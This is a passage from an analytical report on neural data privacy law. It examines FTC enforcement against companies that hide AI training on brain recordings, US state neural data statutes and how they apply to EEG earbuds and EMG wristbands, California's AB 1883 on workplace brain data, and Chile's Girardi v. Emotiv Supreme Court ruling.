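People arguably underrate the FTC. Section 5 does not depend on any definition of neural data, so the FTC can apply it equally to the waveform, the band powers and an inference about the wearer's mood. The agency needs no new law to act against a company that conceals AI training, and the deletion orders show that it can impose concrete remedies. DLA Piper sees the CMG case as further evidence that the agency is willing to use its authority against allegedly deceptive AI claims. In its *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) to the Senate, the FTC likewise called vigorous enforcement its focus.

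Those who find federal protection too weak can cite *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States* (Cabrera, Evereteze and colleagues, 2025), which searched for US policies on neurotechnology issued between 2013 and April 2024 and found eight documents. Seven were reports or recommendations with no legal force, and the only binding one was a Colorado state law. This is good evidence that Congress has not legislated specifically on neurotechnology, but weaker evidence about protection in general, because the search excluded laws that are not about neurotechnology, including HIPAA and the FTC Act.

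The lack of financial penalties is a more serious weakness. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 unless the company has also broken a specific rule or an earlier order. In 2021 the Supreme Court ended the FTC's practice of going straight to federal court to recover customers' money. As DLA Piper explains, the agency may first have to obtain a final cease-and-desist order in its own proceedings, then sue in court and show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that only failed to mention AI training would have a fair chance of keeping the money customers paid.

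In the Interaxon case, the optimists seem right that the FTC already has enough power to investigate and to seek deletion of the model. But it has no way to discover hidden training without a tip or its own inquiry, and it gives companies no strong reason to behave well before they are caught. Its powers also do little against a company that discloses everything and gives customers no choice, though that company might treat its customers worse than Interaxon did.

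### Safeguards for training data

Hanley and colleagues propose safeguards that developers of brain foundation models could adopt without waiting for lawmakers. The last column of the table shows how they would apply to the example earbuds.

| Area | Proposed safeguard | What the earbud maker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Test for membership inference and memorised data; restrict access to the model while the risks are uncertain | Run the tests before letting another company use the model |
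| Consent | Tell people explicitly about general-purpose training and possible commercial, non-medical uses | Ask a separate question about training when the customer sets up the app |
| Bias | Document whose recordings and which devices went into the model; report accuracy for different groups | Check whether the focus score works equally well for women and men |
| Benefit sharing | State in a form that outsiders can audit what goes back to the communities and institutions behind the data | Offer university researchers cheap access to the model |
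| Governance | Involve affected communities early; give reasons for how widely the model is released | Consult people with ADHD before defining "normal" focus |

The bias safeguard addresses the known problem that models can be less accurate for some groups than for others. In one study that Hanley and colleagues cite, a model for detecting Parkinson's disease from EEG was 81% accurate for men and 64% for women. If a foundation model had such a gap, every product built on it could have the same gap.

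Hanley and colleagues' argument about consent is the most relevant to Muse. Older EEG models needed labels for each task, so a collection of seizure recordings was useful mainly for building seizure detectors. This limit gave patients some protection even when they had signed a vague consent form. Pretraining removes that limit. Hanley and colleagues imagine a model trained on recordings that people gave for health research. Its developers release it publicly, and a surveillance company then adapts it to track employees' stress and attention, which neither the participants nor the developers would have expected.

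For existing recordings, they recommend that developers check the original terms and avoid using the data if those terms did not anticipate foundation models, unless the developers get new permission or have a strong justification. When a developer combines datasets with different terms, the strictest terms should apply to all of them for now. Emotiv has trained a model on its own data and a public archive of hospital EEG, so under this rule it would have to respect the hospital patients' terms as well as its customers'.

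These safeguards are voluntary and would leave companies with less data. Many customers ignore optional questions, and those who agree to share their recordings may differ from those who don't, which could make the model less accurate for everyone else. Hanley and colleagues do not claim to have answered the harder question of whether anyone can give informed consent to uses nobody has thought of yet. Emotiv's customers learn from the opt-in that training will happen, but Emotiv can't tell them what the model will eventually do.

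Interaxon could most easily have asked its customers for permission before it removed their names and email addresses from the recordings. If the company kept a way to link each recording to an account, it could still ask them and exclude those who refuse when it next trains the model, but the recordings would be less anonymous than they appear. If it destroyed the link, stolen recordings would be harder to trace to customers, but the company can no longer remove the recordings of a customer who objects.

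## Neural data laws in the US states

The FTC can act against a company that hides its use of customer data to train AI, but it has no general rule requiring companies to ask customers first, as some state privacy laws do. By December 2026, five states had laws that mention neural data or neurotechnology by name: Colorado, California, Montana, Connecticut and Vermont. Delaware's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

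Most of these states extended an older law. Colorado, California and Connecticut added neural data to the "sensitive" information in their general consumer privacy laws, and Montana added it to a law on genetic testing. A customer's protection therefore depends on how neural data is defined, what the older law requires and who must comply with it. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) compares the first four laws, and the table adds details from the statutes.

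| | Colorado (HB24-1058) | California (SB 1223) | Montana (SB 163) | Connecticut (SB 1295) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2024 | January 2025 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
| Definition | Information from measuring nervous system activity that a device can process | Information from measuring nervous system activity | Information from neurotechnology or from measuring nervous system activity, and data associated with neural activity | Any information from measuring central nervous system activity |
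| Nervous system | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral, minus physical effects such as movement | Central only |
| Identification required? | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Inferred data | Consent for some sensitive inferences | Not neural data if inferred from non-neural information | No specific rule | Customers may see inferences about themselves |
| Customer's choice | Opt-in consent | Opt-out, through a right to limit use | Opt-in, with separate consent for transfers and secondary uses | Opt-in consent, also for sale |
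| Companies covered | Those with data on over 100,000 people a year, or that profit from selling data on 25,000 | Those with revenue over $25 million, that trade or share data on 100,000 people or households, or that earn half their revenue from selling data | Those that offer consumer genetic tests or handle genetic data | Any that handle sensitive data |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and district attorneys | Attorney general and state privacy agency | Attorney general | Attorney general |

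Vermont is missing from the table because its 2026 law, H.814, imposes no specific duties on companies. It recognises six rights, including privacy of mental and neural data, freedom of thought and protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the law has no procedure for exercising these rights and no enforcement mechanism. If a device maker ignored a Vermont customer's objection to AI training on her recordings, she would have to rely on some other law.

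Delaware's two bills are more demanding. According to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026), companies that handle data on as few as 10,000 consumers will need opt-in consent for neural data. Inferences from other data will also count as sensitive if a company uses them to reveal a sensitive category, such as pregnancy.

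### Which companies must comply

Many makers of brain-sensing devices are too small to be covered by the Colorado and California laws. A company selling only headphones at $499, the price of the Neurable One, would have to sell about 50,000 pairs a year to pass California's revenue threshold. Connecticut used to have similar exemptions, but since July 2026 its law has applied to any company that processes sensitive data about the state's consumers (WilmerHale, *Connecticut Amends Its Data Privacy Act to Increase Data Protections*, 2026). Connecticut may be the only one of the four states whose neural data rules apply to a small start-up.

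Montana's neural data bill became law in May 2025 after the governor neither signed nor vetoed it for ten days, according to Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025). Legislators added "neurotechnology data" throughout the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act but did not change the definition of the companies that must comply. In the Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025), an "entity" is still an organisation that offers consumer genetic tests or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. This definition excludes the maker of the example earbuds, which does neither.

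This looks like a drafting mistake. The legislators complained in their findings that consumer neurotechnology operates "without regulation or data protection standards", so they presumably meant to regulate the companies that sell it. A court could try to follow that purpose, but the definition is hard to read any other way. A company that sold only headbands would probably not have to comply unless it also sold DNA tests.

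The Montana law is the strictest of the four for the companies it does cover. Those companies need separate consent before transferring recordings to a third party, which they must name, and before using them for anything beyond the product's primary purpose. They also need express consent to disclose the data to an employer or a health, life or long-term care insurer. They may not store the data in countries that the US government has designated as foreign adversaries.

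### Colorado's link to identification

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) added "biological data" to the state's list of sensitive data. The bill defines this as data from processing, measuring or analysing a person's bodily or neural properties, if someone uses it or intends to use it "for identification purposes". The next sentence adds that biological data "includes neural data". The maker of the example earbuds knows who each customer is from her account and uses her EEG only to calculate a focus score. Whether it needs her consent depends on whether the identification condition also applies to neural data.

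On a narrow reading, neural data is one kind of biological data and has to meet the same condition, so the law would apply to a headset that recognises its owner by brainwaves but not to earbuds that only measure focus. On a broad reading, the second sentence makes all neural data sensitive, whatever a company uses it for.

The bill's opening declaration supports the broad reading. In it, the legislators said they would add both biological data and neural data to the definition of sensitive data. They also found that neural data always contains information that may link it to an identifiable person, so they may have thought a separate test was unnecessary. But the part of the bill that changes the law adds only biological data to the list, which supports the narrow reading.

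The broad reading seems stronger. The definition of biological data already mentions neural properties and activities, so the sentence that includes neural data would add almost nothing if that data still had to meet the identification condition. Courts usually try to avoid reading a sentence as pointless. Still, a company that never uses EEG to identify anyone would have a serious defence.

### California's exclusion of non-neural sources

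California's definition of neural data has no identification condition. SB 1223 amended the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) so that neural data covers information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system, if it is "not inferred from nonneural information". The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024) recommended supporting the bill because it would give this information more protection.

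Without the exclusion, the definition would cover almost everything a person does, because typing speed, heart rate and tone of voice all depend on the nervous system. Makers of keyboards and fitness trackers might then have been handling neural data. But the exclusion also means that the same conclusion can have a different legal status depending on how a company reached it. The conclusion that a woman is anxious may be neural data if the example earbuds infer it from EEG, but it is not if her phone infers it from her typing, even if the phone is right more often. Scholars who oppose source-based rules, which depend on where data come from, object to this result.

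Products that combine neural and non-neural data are harder to classify. If the earbuds also measured pulse, and a model used both signals to estimate stress, the estimate would be partly inferred from non-neural information. The definition doesn't specify whether that is enough to exclude it. Headbands that use light to track oxygen in the brain's blood supply raise a similar question, because their software infers nerve cell activity from measurements of blood. A maker could argue that the result is inferred from non-neural information, although most customers would call it a brain scan.

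### California's right to limit use

In California, a company doesn't need a customer's permission to collect neural data, but the customer can tell the company to limit how it uses the data. Spivack and Victory point out that the extra protection for sensitive information applies only if the company collects or processes the information for "the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer".

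The example earbuds probably meet this condition because their purpose is to infer attention. The maker could argue that a characteristic must last, as a personality trait does, while attention changes by the minute. That argument would be weaker if the app also stored a personal baseline and told the customer that she concentrates best in the mornings.

The right to limit is harder to apply to AI training, because a developer can pretrain a brain foundation model without inferring anything about the people whose recordings it uses. If a company collected recordings only for pretraining, its customers might have no right to limit it. The earbud maker would find it harder to claim that it doesn't collect recordings to infer things about its customers, because it uses the same recordings to calculate a focus score.

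Even where the right to limit applies, a company may still use sensitive information as an average customer would reasonably expect, and for certain business purposes, including improving its own product. The earbud maker could therefore keep training its focus model on the recordings of a customer who had told it to limit their use. It would have much more trouble justifying their use to train a general-purpose model that it licensed to other companies. This kind of training is what troubled people about Interaxon, so the right may help in a similar case if customers learn of the training in time to exercise it.

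### The laws applied to three products

The next table compares the example earbuds with an EMG wristband for controlling a computer, and with an app that estimates its user's mood from typing or heart rate, assuming that each maker is large enough for the Colorado and California laws to apply.

| | Colorado | California | Montana | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example earbuds | Covered on the broad reading | Covered, with a right to limit some uses | Neurotechnology data, but the maker probably need not comply | Covered |
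| EMG wristband | Probably covered on the broad reading | Probably neural data, but perhaps no right to limit | Probably excluded as movement | Not neural data |
| Mood guess from typing or heart rate | Not neural data, but may need consent as a health inference | Not neural data | Not neural data | Not neural data, but may be health data |

The law is least settled for wristbands that record muscle activity. Muscles are not part of the nervous system, but Colorado and California include the peripheral nervous system in their definitions, and the nerves that drive those muscles are part of it. The recordings are therefore probably neural data in both states. If the maker only uses them to turn finger movements into clicks, it is not inferring the wearer's characteristics, so California's right to limit the use of sensitive personal information would not apply. The right would apply if the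 maker began to analyse the same signal for tremor.

Montana's definition also includes the peripheral nervous system, but it excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as motor activity. A maker would argue that muscle signals are such an effect. A customer could answer that the band can detect an intention to move before any movement is visible. Connecticut's definition covers only the central nervous system, so this dispute would not arise there. A related Connecticut bill of 2025, Legiplex's *Substitute Bill No. 1356*, still included the peripheral nervous system, so the legislators had the wider wording available.

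None of the four definitions covers the mood app, but other parts of the same laws might. Colorado's privacy rules require consent for certain sensitive inferences, including those about a person's mental health. Connecticut's law protects "consumer health data", which now includes personal data used to identify someone's physical or mental health condition, diagnosis or status, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Data Privacy Act Updates Go Into Effect This Year* (2026). An app that labels its user "depressed" would probably come under both rules, while one that only reports a bad mood on a given day might come under neither. Connecticut's attorney general could argue, however, that the word "status" covers a bad mood.

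Washington's My Health My Data Act may protect users of the mood app better than any neural data law. It covers health information that companies infer from other data, including through machine learning, and it allows residents to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine lists it among the state health laws that already apply to consumer neurotechnology.

### Whether a focus score is neural data

The raw voltage from the earbuds clearly comes from measuring the nervous system, and the band powers are a simple calculation from that voltage. The focus score is a model's estimate about the wearer, and the statutes do not specify whether it is still information "generated by" the measurement.

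California's wording suggests that a score inferred from neural information can count as neural data. The definition excludes only inferences from non-neural information, and that exclusion would be unnecessary if no inference could count. Connecticut's definition covers "any information" from the measurement, and Montana's extends to data associated with neural activity, so the score probably fits both.

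Colorado's wording, by contrast, suggests that neural data excludes the results of analysis. The law's definition of biological data covers processing, measurement and analysis, but its definition of neural data mentions only measurement. Legislators apparently knew how to include the results of analysis and did not do so for neural data. However, a score cannot exist without the measurement it is based on, and the law's findings show that legislators were worried mainly about what companies could learn from brain recordings.

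Baker McKenzie's *Minding Your Data* (2024) notes that the California law also protects personal information that "reveals" neural data. This wording does little to protect a focus score, because nobody can reconstruct a brainwave from a single number such as 72. It would do more to protect a detailed table of band powers or an embedding.

Whether scores count as neural data matters most when the maker wants to share them without sharing recordings. If they do, the maker needs opt-in consent to sell them in Connecticut. Otherwise, unless the scores reveal something else sensitive, such as an illness, they are ordinary personal data, and the maker can sell them until the customer opts out. Connecticut customers can at least see the inferences a company has drawn from their personal data under the 2026 amendments, WilmerHale reports. California's right to deletion covers information that a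 business collected from the customer, so a maker could argue that it need not delete a score it calculated itself.

### Training on de-identified recordings

The California, Colorado and Connecticut privacy laws do not apply to de-identified data, so a company may train on de-identified recordings without consent, just as a hospital may under HIPAA. All three states require more than deleting names. The company must ensure that nobody can reasonably link the data to a particular person, commit publicly to keeping it de-identified, and bind anyone who receives it to the same rule.

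Whether EEG data can meet this test depends largely on who holds it, because a headband maker with other recordings of the same customers can match the data to those recordings far more easily than a stranger can. If Interaxon kept such recordings in customers' accounts, it would have to show that it could not reasonably match them to its training data. A Colorado regulator could also cite the legislature's finding that neural data always contains information that may link it to a person, although such a finding is not a binding rule.

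On a strict reading of Colorado's law, a company would need consent even to de-identify recordings for training. The recordings are still sensitive data when the company starts to remove the names, and the law treats modifying personal data as a form of processing, which requires consent. Companies would reply that this punishes them for protecting privacy, and the statutes do not settle the point.

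If the recordings are not de-identified, Colorado and Connecticut require consent through a clear affirmative act, and accepting general terms of use does not count. The statement that Interaxon added to its privacy policy after the *Science* investigation therefore does not meet the consent requirement in either state. According to Spivack and Victory's summary, Connecticut makes an exception for processing that is reasonably necessary for its intended purpose. The earbud maker could rely on this exception to calculate a focus score, but using it to build a general brain model would be hard to justify.

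Connecticut's 2025 act requires companies to disclose in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. A brain foundation model learns from voltages rather than text, so a headband maker could train one on personal data and still truthfully say that it doesn't use the data to train large language models.

Withdrawing consent may not help a Colorado customer either. The company must then delete her sensitive data or make it permanently anonymous or inaccessible, so it could anonymise her recordings and keep training on them. If she stops using the product, the company must get her consent again after 24 months to continue processing her data, a rule that none of the other three states has for neural data. This rule would not stop the company from keeping a model it had already trained.

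Montana's exception for de-identified data covers only genetic data that a company obtained from someone else. Montana therefore still protects de-identified brain recordings, but only from companies that also deal in genetic information.

### California's 2026 law on brain data at work

California has gone further for employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional states or to collect their neural data. The law sets no start date, so by default it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

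AB 1883's ban on collecting neural data is a source-based rule that uses SB 1223's definition of the term. Its ban on emotion recognition is a use-based rule, which depends on what someone does with data, regardless of its source. An employer therefore may not use AI to guess employees' moods from their typing, even though the guess is not neural data. The EU has a similar ban on emotion recognition at work. AB 1883 has no exception for employees who consent, which makes sense because few people feel free to refuse a request from their boss.

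AB 1883 was originally much broader. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) includes summaries of earlier versions, which would also have restricted facial recognition, banned drawing conclusions from the way people walk, and barred employers from inferring religious beliefs, disability or other personal characteristics. Legislators dropped those provisions. The April version protected independent contractors, but the final law covers only employees.

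The California Labor Federation sponsored the bill, and more than a dozen labour and privacy groups supported it. The opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce, the grocers' association and groups representing cities and counties. The city and county groups warned that the bill could outlaw key fobs, security cameras and other routine tools, and said that some of the technologies it named "conjure images from science fiction" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1883*, 2026). The committee replied that companies were already marketing tools that claim to collect neural data or detect emotions.

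The local governments reasonably objected to the early drafts, which prohibited any tool that inferred whether workers were engaged in legally protected activity, such as organising a union. The objection that this is science fiction is less convincing. Lost Coast Outpost's *Would You Trust Your Boss With Data About Your Brain?* (2026) describes SmartCap headbands, which monitor the alertness of truck drivers and miners, and a Chinese power company that has reportedly sent employees home because of readings from sensors in their hats. Such devices may not work well, but a worker can lose a shift over a bad fatigue score whether or not it is accurate.

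SmartCap may well remain legal in California because the final law does not prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". In the April version, the safety clause applied only if the tool did not use AI to collect neural data or infer emotions, but legislators later removed that condition. A trucking company could therefore argue that it may monitor drivers' EEG to prevent crashes. A warehouse might make the same argument for monitoring the concentration of everyone near a forklift, and the law does not define safety in a way that would rule this out. The law separately exempts some aircraft and defence work that has to comply with federal rules.

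Enforcement is also weaker than the sponsors wanted. The state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $500 per violation. If an employer monitored 200 people and each counted as one violation, the maximum would be $100,000. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed employees' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, though the final text still lists employees among those who may recover a penalty. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (September 2026), the California Farm Bureau still described a private right to sue and objected that the bill would severely restrain safety and management tools.

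It is unclear whether the law applies to an employer who asks staff to send in their weekly scores from the example earbuds. A surveillance tool includes any device that "facilitates the collection" of employee data, so the earbuds could qualify even though the staff own them. But a focus score may not be neural data, and attention is not obviously an emotional state. An employee would have a stronger case if the app reported stress or mood, because the employer would then be using AI to learn about her emotions.

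### The dispute over differing state rules

Companies complain that the rules differ from state to state. In Bloomberg Law's *Brain Data Companies Brace for Patchwork of Privacy Regulations* (2025), executives warned that compliance costs could confine businesses to certain states or to academic research. Florian Solzbacher, co-founder of the implant maker Blackrock Neurotech, objected that the laws put very different technologies under one "big umbrella". Ryan Field, the head of Kernel, which sells brain-scanning helmets to researchers, said he would wait until someone told him he was breaking a law. He also thought legislators were reacting to a "sci-fi future".

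The number of rules is likely to grow. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) surveys that year's neural data bills and warns companies of many new requirements. Lost Coast Outpost reported in August that legislators in Alabama, Illinois, New York and Virginia were among those considering bills. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* notes that some proposals include civil penalties or let customers sue, so a company that waits to comply may face larger claims than it would today.

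Supporters of the laws answer that customers are more likely to buy a device they trust. The Neurorights Foundation, which co-sponsored California's SB 1223, argued that the bill's safeguards "should only boost confidence" in neurotechnology, according to TAG24's *California introduces new consumer privacy protections for brain data*. Jared Genser, the foundation's general counsel, wants a national law. Neurable's co-founder Adam Molnar told Bloomberg Law that his company had based its practices on state privacy laws even before they covered neural data, so a start-up can evidently comply. But Molnar also said that Neurable had at first asked users to opt in for every data point and had stopped because this was too burdensome.

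The industry's complaint is strongest where the rules are unclear. A wristband maker cannot easily tell whether its recordings count as neural data in Montana, and neither can the maker of a focus app in Colorado. Legislators could fix this with little effort, which would also help customers, who cannot tell which rights they have.

The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker, because the four laws differ mainly in what they cover and how much they require. A company could satisfy the main consent rules of all four states with one app that asks every American customer for consent and obtains separate permission for AI training and for each transfer. It would collect less training data that way, which may be the real drawback for companies that want to build brain foundation models. Connecticut partly addresses Solzbacher's concern about medical companies by exempting organisations that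 HIPAA already covers, but Montana exempts patient data only if the organisation obtains an additional consent.

A single federal law would end the dispute only if companies and privacy advocates agreed on how strict it should be. A weak law that overrode the states would make compliance cheaper, but it could take away the opt-in consent that people in Colorado and Connecticut now have. A national rule is unlikely soon. Even the MIND Act, which would only require a study, has not advanced in Congress, and Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers did not expect it to in an election year.

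## Girardi v. Emotiv in Chile's Supreme Court

Chile protected brain activity in its constitution, rather than in privacy law as several US states did, and left the details to a later law. Chile's Congress has not passed that law, so the Supreme Court decided a 2023 case about a consumer EEG headset without it. The court ordered the maker, Emotiv, to delete one customer's recordings and told two government agencies to review the headset. It also held that a company must ask for consent to use recordings for research, even if it makes them anonymous.

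### The 2021 amendment

The amendment, Law 21.383 of October 2021, added a paragraph to the part of the constitution that protects life and physical and mental integrity. It requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect those rights. It also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people and to "especially protect brain activity, as well as the information coming from it". A focus score calculated from EEG would probably count as this information. The law's official title, as recorded in the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024), refers only to science and technology at the service of people.

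Five senators proposed the amendment. One of them, the doctor Guido Girardi, had worked on the idea since 2019 with Rafael Yuste, the Columbia University neuroscientist who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation. They planned to add five "neurorights" to the constitution: mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to cognitive enhancement, and protection from biased algorithms. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) recounts that legislators struggled to define terms such as "mind" and "thoughts", and that the final text contains none of the five neurorights. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to none. In the lower house, 143 members approved the proposal in principle, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues take this near-unanimity as a sign that nobody debated the proposal properly.

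### Girardi's complaint

In March 2022 Girardi, by then a former senator, received an Emotiv Insight, a wireless EEG headset that he had bought on the company's website. To use it he opened an account on Emotiv's cloud service and installed its software, accepting the company's terms each time. By accepting them he granted Emotiv a worldwide, irrevocable and perpetual licence over his brain data, according to Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*. He chose the free version of the software, which stored his recordings in the cloud but did not let him export them unless he paid.

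Girardi sued in April 2022, according to OlarteMoure's *Historic data protection ruling* (2023). He used a protection action, a fast procedure for people who say an illegal or arbitrary act has taken away, disturbed or threatened one of their constitutional rights. He argued that hackers could steal his recordings, that someone could link them back to him, and that Emotiv could sell or reuse them without his permission. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for "scientific and historical" research even after a customer closed the account.

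Girardi asked the court to make Emotiv delete his data and rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean customers, and to stop sales of the Insight in Chile until Emotiv had done so.

### Emotiv's defence and the first ruling

Emotiv replied that the Insight was not a medical device and that Girardi had expressly consented to its handling of his brain data. The company argued that he could withdraw this consent at any time, but that he had never asked it to delete anything and had not answered its emails. A right to withdraw consent at any time is hard to reconcile with an irrevocable licence, unless the licence was meant to cover only data that Emotiv could no longer connect to him.

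Emotiv called the dangers Girardi listed hypothetical and common to any online service. It said that it followed the EU's data protection rules, that it pseudonymised its data by storing names separately from the rest, and that the recordings it kept for research were fully anonymised. Chile's 1999 privacy law defines data that nobody can associate with an identifiable person as "statistical data", and the company argued that the law therefore did not apply to such data.

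The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected Girardi's claim on 24 May 2023. The legal scholar Francisco Pino Pino explains in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (2025) that the judges treated the dispute mainly as a matter of contract. They found that Girardi had agreed to the terms at every stage and had shown no specific and imminent threat to his rights. They did hold that the privacy law applies to private companies like Emotiv, even when they operate online. They also ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data within 15 days, because the company had said it was willing to.

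### Consent before anonymisation

The Supreme Court reversed this decision on 9 August 2023. *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) describes the ruling as unanimous.

The judges began with the constitutional amendment, but their argument about data rests on Law 20.120, a 2006 statute on research involving human beings. Under that law, participants must consent in advance, expressly and freely, after learning the research's purpose, benefits and risks. The judges held that Emotiv, in its argument about statistical data, had skipped the earlier question of whether the customer had agreed to research at all. They added that a company may not reuse information for a new purpose without the person's knowledge and approval. Accepting a product's terms as a customer did not count as consent to research, so Emotiv needed specific consent that stated the research's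 purpose.

US law generally lets a company de-identify recordings and then train a model on them without asking, but the Chilean court's reasoning requires the company to ask first. The court therefore did not need to decide whether EEG can ever be truly anonymous.

The judges did not explain how a headset company could comply with the rest of the research statute. The law requires a written record of consent signed by the participant, the head of the research project and the director of the institution where it takes place. The company must also ask for consent again if the terms of the research change, unless an ethics committee considers the change minor. Taken literally, these rules would exclude a tick box in an app. The opt-in that Emotiv promised for AI training in 2026 satisfies the court's main point, that consent must be requested separately, but not the formalities.

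It is also uncertain whether AI training counts as scientific research. The maker of the example earbuds could argue that it trains its focus model to improve a product, not to experiment on people. That argument would be weaker for a general-purpose brain model, and the court's broader statement about new uses seems to cover both kinds of model. However, a Chilean judgment binds only the parties, so another court could decide differently.

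### The orders and the question of sale

The Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete everything in its cloud that related to Girardi's use of the headset, but the order does not mention any models Emotiv had trained on his recordings. If the company really had anonymized some of the recordings, it could not have found and deleted those either.

The court also told the customs service and the Institute of Public Health, which regulates medicines and medical devices, to examine the Insight and make sure that its sale, use and data handling complied with the law. The judgment did not ban the headset or order Emotiv to change its privacy policy, though Girardi had asked for both. Open Forum incorrectly reports that the court banned the headset until Emotiv revised the policy.

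The court's order addressed both whether a company may sell a headset and what it may do with the recordings, two questions that US law treats separately. The court held that Emotiv had violated the rights to integrity and privacy by selling the Insight without all the necessary authorisations and before the health authority had studied it. It considered such a study essential because brain activity had once been private and measured only in medical settings.

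The order was attractive because no authority would otherwise have examined the whole product before customers used it. But the health institute and the health ministry had already told the appeals court that the Insight needed no authorisation for sale. The only missing document was a customs certificate, which lets goods travel from the customs area to their destination and involves no safety assessment. The buyer normally applies for this certificate when a device is imported for personal use.

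The health institute was also a strange choice to check how a company handles data. Chile had no data protection agency at the time, which may be why the court turned to an existing regulator. Carlos Lara, who heads the Chilean digital rights group Derechos Digitales, told Spichak of concerns that the constitutional provision had changed the health authorities' functions and caused confusion about data protection law.

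### What happened afterwards

The new review reached the same conclusion as the old one. In January 2024 the customs service answered that it would treat the Insight as a medical device if the health institute did. The institute concluded that the headset was not a medical device, and four outside experts agreed. The institute added that if the courts still wanted to apply the research statute, they should ask the regional health authority, which enforces that law.

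This went against the idea that a health regulator should approve such headsets before sale, but it does not refute the court's argument about consent. A company can do research with recordings from a device that has no medical purpose, just as a psychologist can with a questionnaire.

The judgment also did not make similar cases easy for others to win. In July 2024, an appeals court in Valparaíso rejected a protection action over a scheme that gave people cryptocurrency for iris scans. The claimant had not established that the disputed act took place or that the action was filed in time, and had sued the wrong party.

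A separate neurorights bill, introduced in 2020, was meant to implement the amendment. It would require strict and specific consent and extend the research statute to neurotechnology. Belisario and colleagues report that the bill is still pending and think it unlikely to be revived. They relay doctors' objections that its definition of neurotechnology is broad enough to include deep brain stimulation and brain monitoring during surgery. If the bill banned such technology for patients who cannot consent, a paralysed person who could communicate only through a brain-computer interface might be denied one.

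A general data protection law is likely to matter more to headset owners. Law 21.719, published in December 2024, rewrites Chile's 1999 privacy law and creates a data protection agency. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, according to Gobierno Digital, the government's digital service. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported that Congress approved a delay in November 2026. 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) gives the new date as 15 October 2027.

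The new law's definition of sensitive data includes health data, biometric data and a person's "human biological profile" (Diario Oficial, 2024). It does not name brain data, though EEG could fit any of these categories. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a company must consider every means that could reasonably be used to identify them. Headset makers would probably find this test about as hard to meet as the similar one in the US state laws.

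Chile is also working on an AI law, which could cover what models infer. The bill was still in the Senate in November 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026). Corvalán (2026) reported in *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno* that the government wanted to replace its preventive, European-style approach with a more flexible one.

### How much depended on the amendment

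Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write that the amendment led to the ruling. Pino Pino argues that the judges mentioned the new paragraph without interpreting or using it, and that the case was really about data protection. The table compares what the court decided with the available law.

| Decision | Legal basis available | Was the amendment necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotiv must delete Girardi's data | The 1999 privacy law | No, the appeals court had already ordered deletion |
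| Research needs specific consent | The 2006 research statute | No |
| Emotiv violated his privacy | The constitutional right to privacy, which has expressly included data protection since 2018 | No |
| Emotiv violated his mental integrity | The older constitutional right to physical and mental integrity | Probably not |
| Authorities must study the headset before sale | The amendment and a general duty of care that the court attributed to the state | Perhaps, since the health authorities knew of no ordinary rule that required it |

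Pino Pino therefore seems largely right about the legal reasoning. The judgment relied on the amendment most for the review before sale, and that review changed nothing. Even this part has a weak legal basis, because the amendment requires legislators to write rules but does not itself require anyone to approve a headset.

But the amendment may have changed how seriously the judges took the complaint. Pino Pino objects that they were unusually lenient about procedure, because Girardi had still not shown that anyone had misused his recordings. The judges called the amendment a direct mandate of protection, and without it they might have agreed with the appeals court that the risks were too abstract.

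Critics also think Girardi was poorly suited to bring the case. Belisario and colleagues describe the case as a staged event meant to lend legitimacy to the neurorights bill. They add that a doctor and former legislator who had promoted laws on technology was hardly a vulnerable customer. The criticism of his motives is fair, but his expertise matters little to the question of consent. Other customers also had to accept standard terms, and most would have understood them less well than he did.

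### Whether people need new neurorights

Supporters of neurorights argue that older laws were not written with brain recordings in mind. The Neurorights Foundation examined seven international human rights treaties and concluded that they do not protect brain data sufficiently. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste add that these recordings reflect subconscious and involuntary activity, so a person can reveal something without knowing it. They reason that if freedom of thought is absolute, data that someone could use to infer a thought should be protected too. Chile's example has had some influence. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul adopted a similar amendment in 2023, and legislators in Ecuador, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay have introduced bills.

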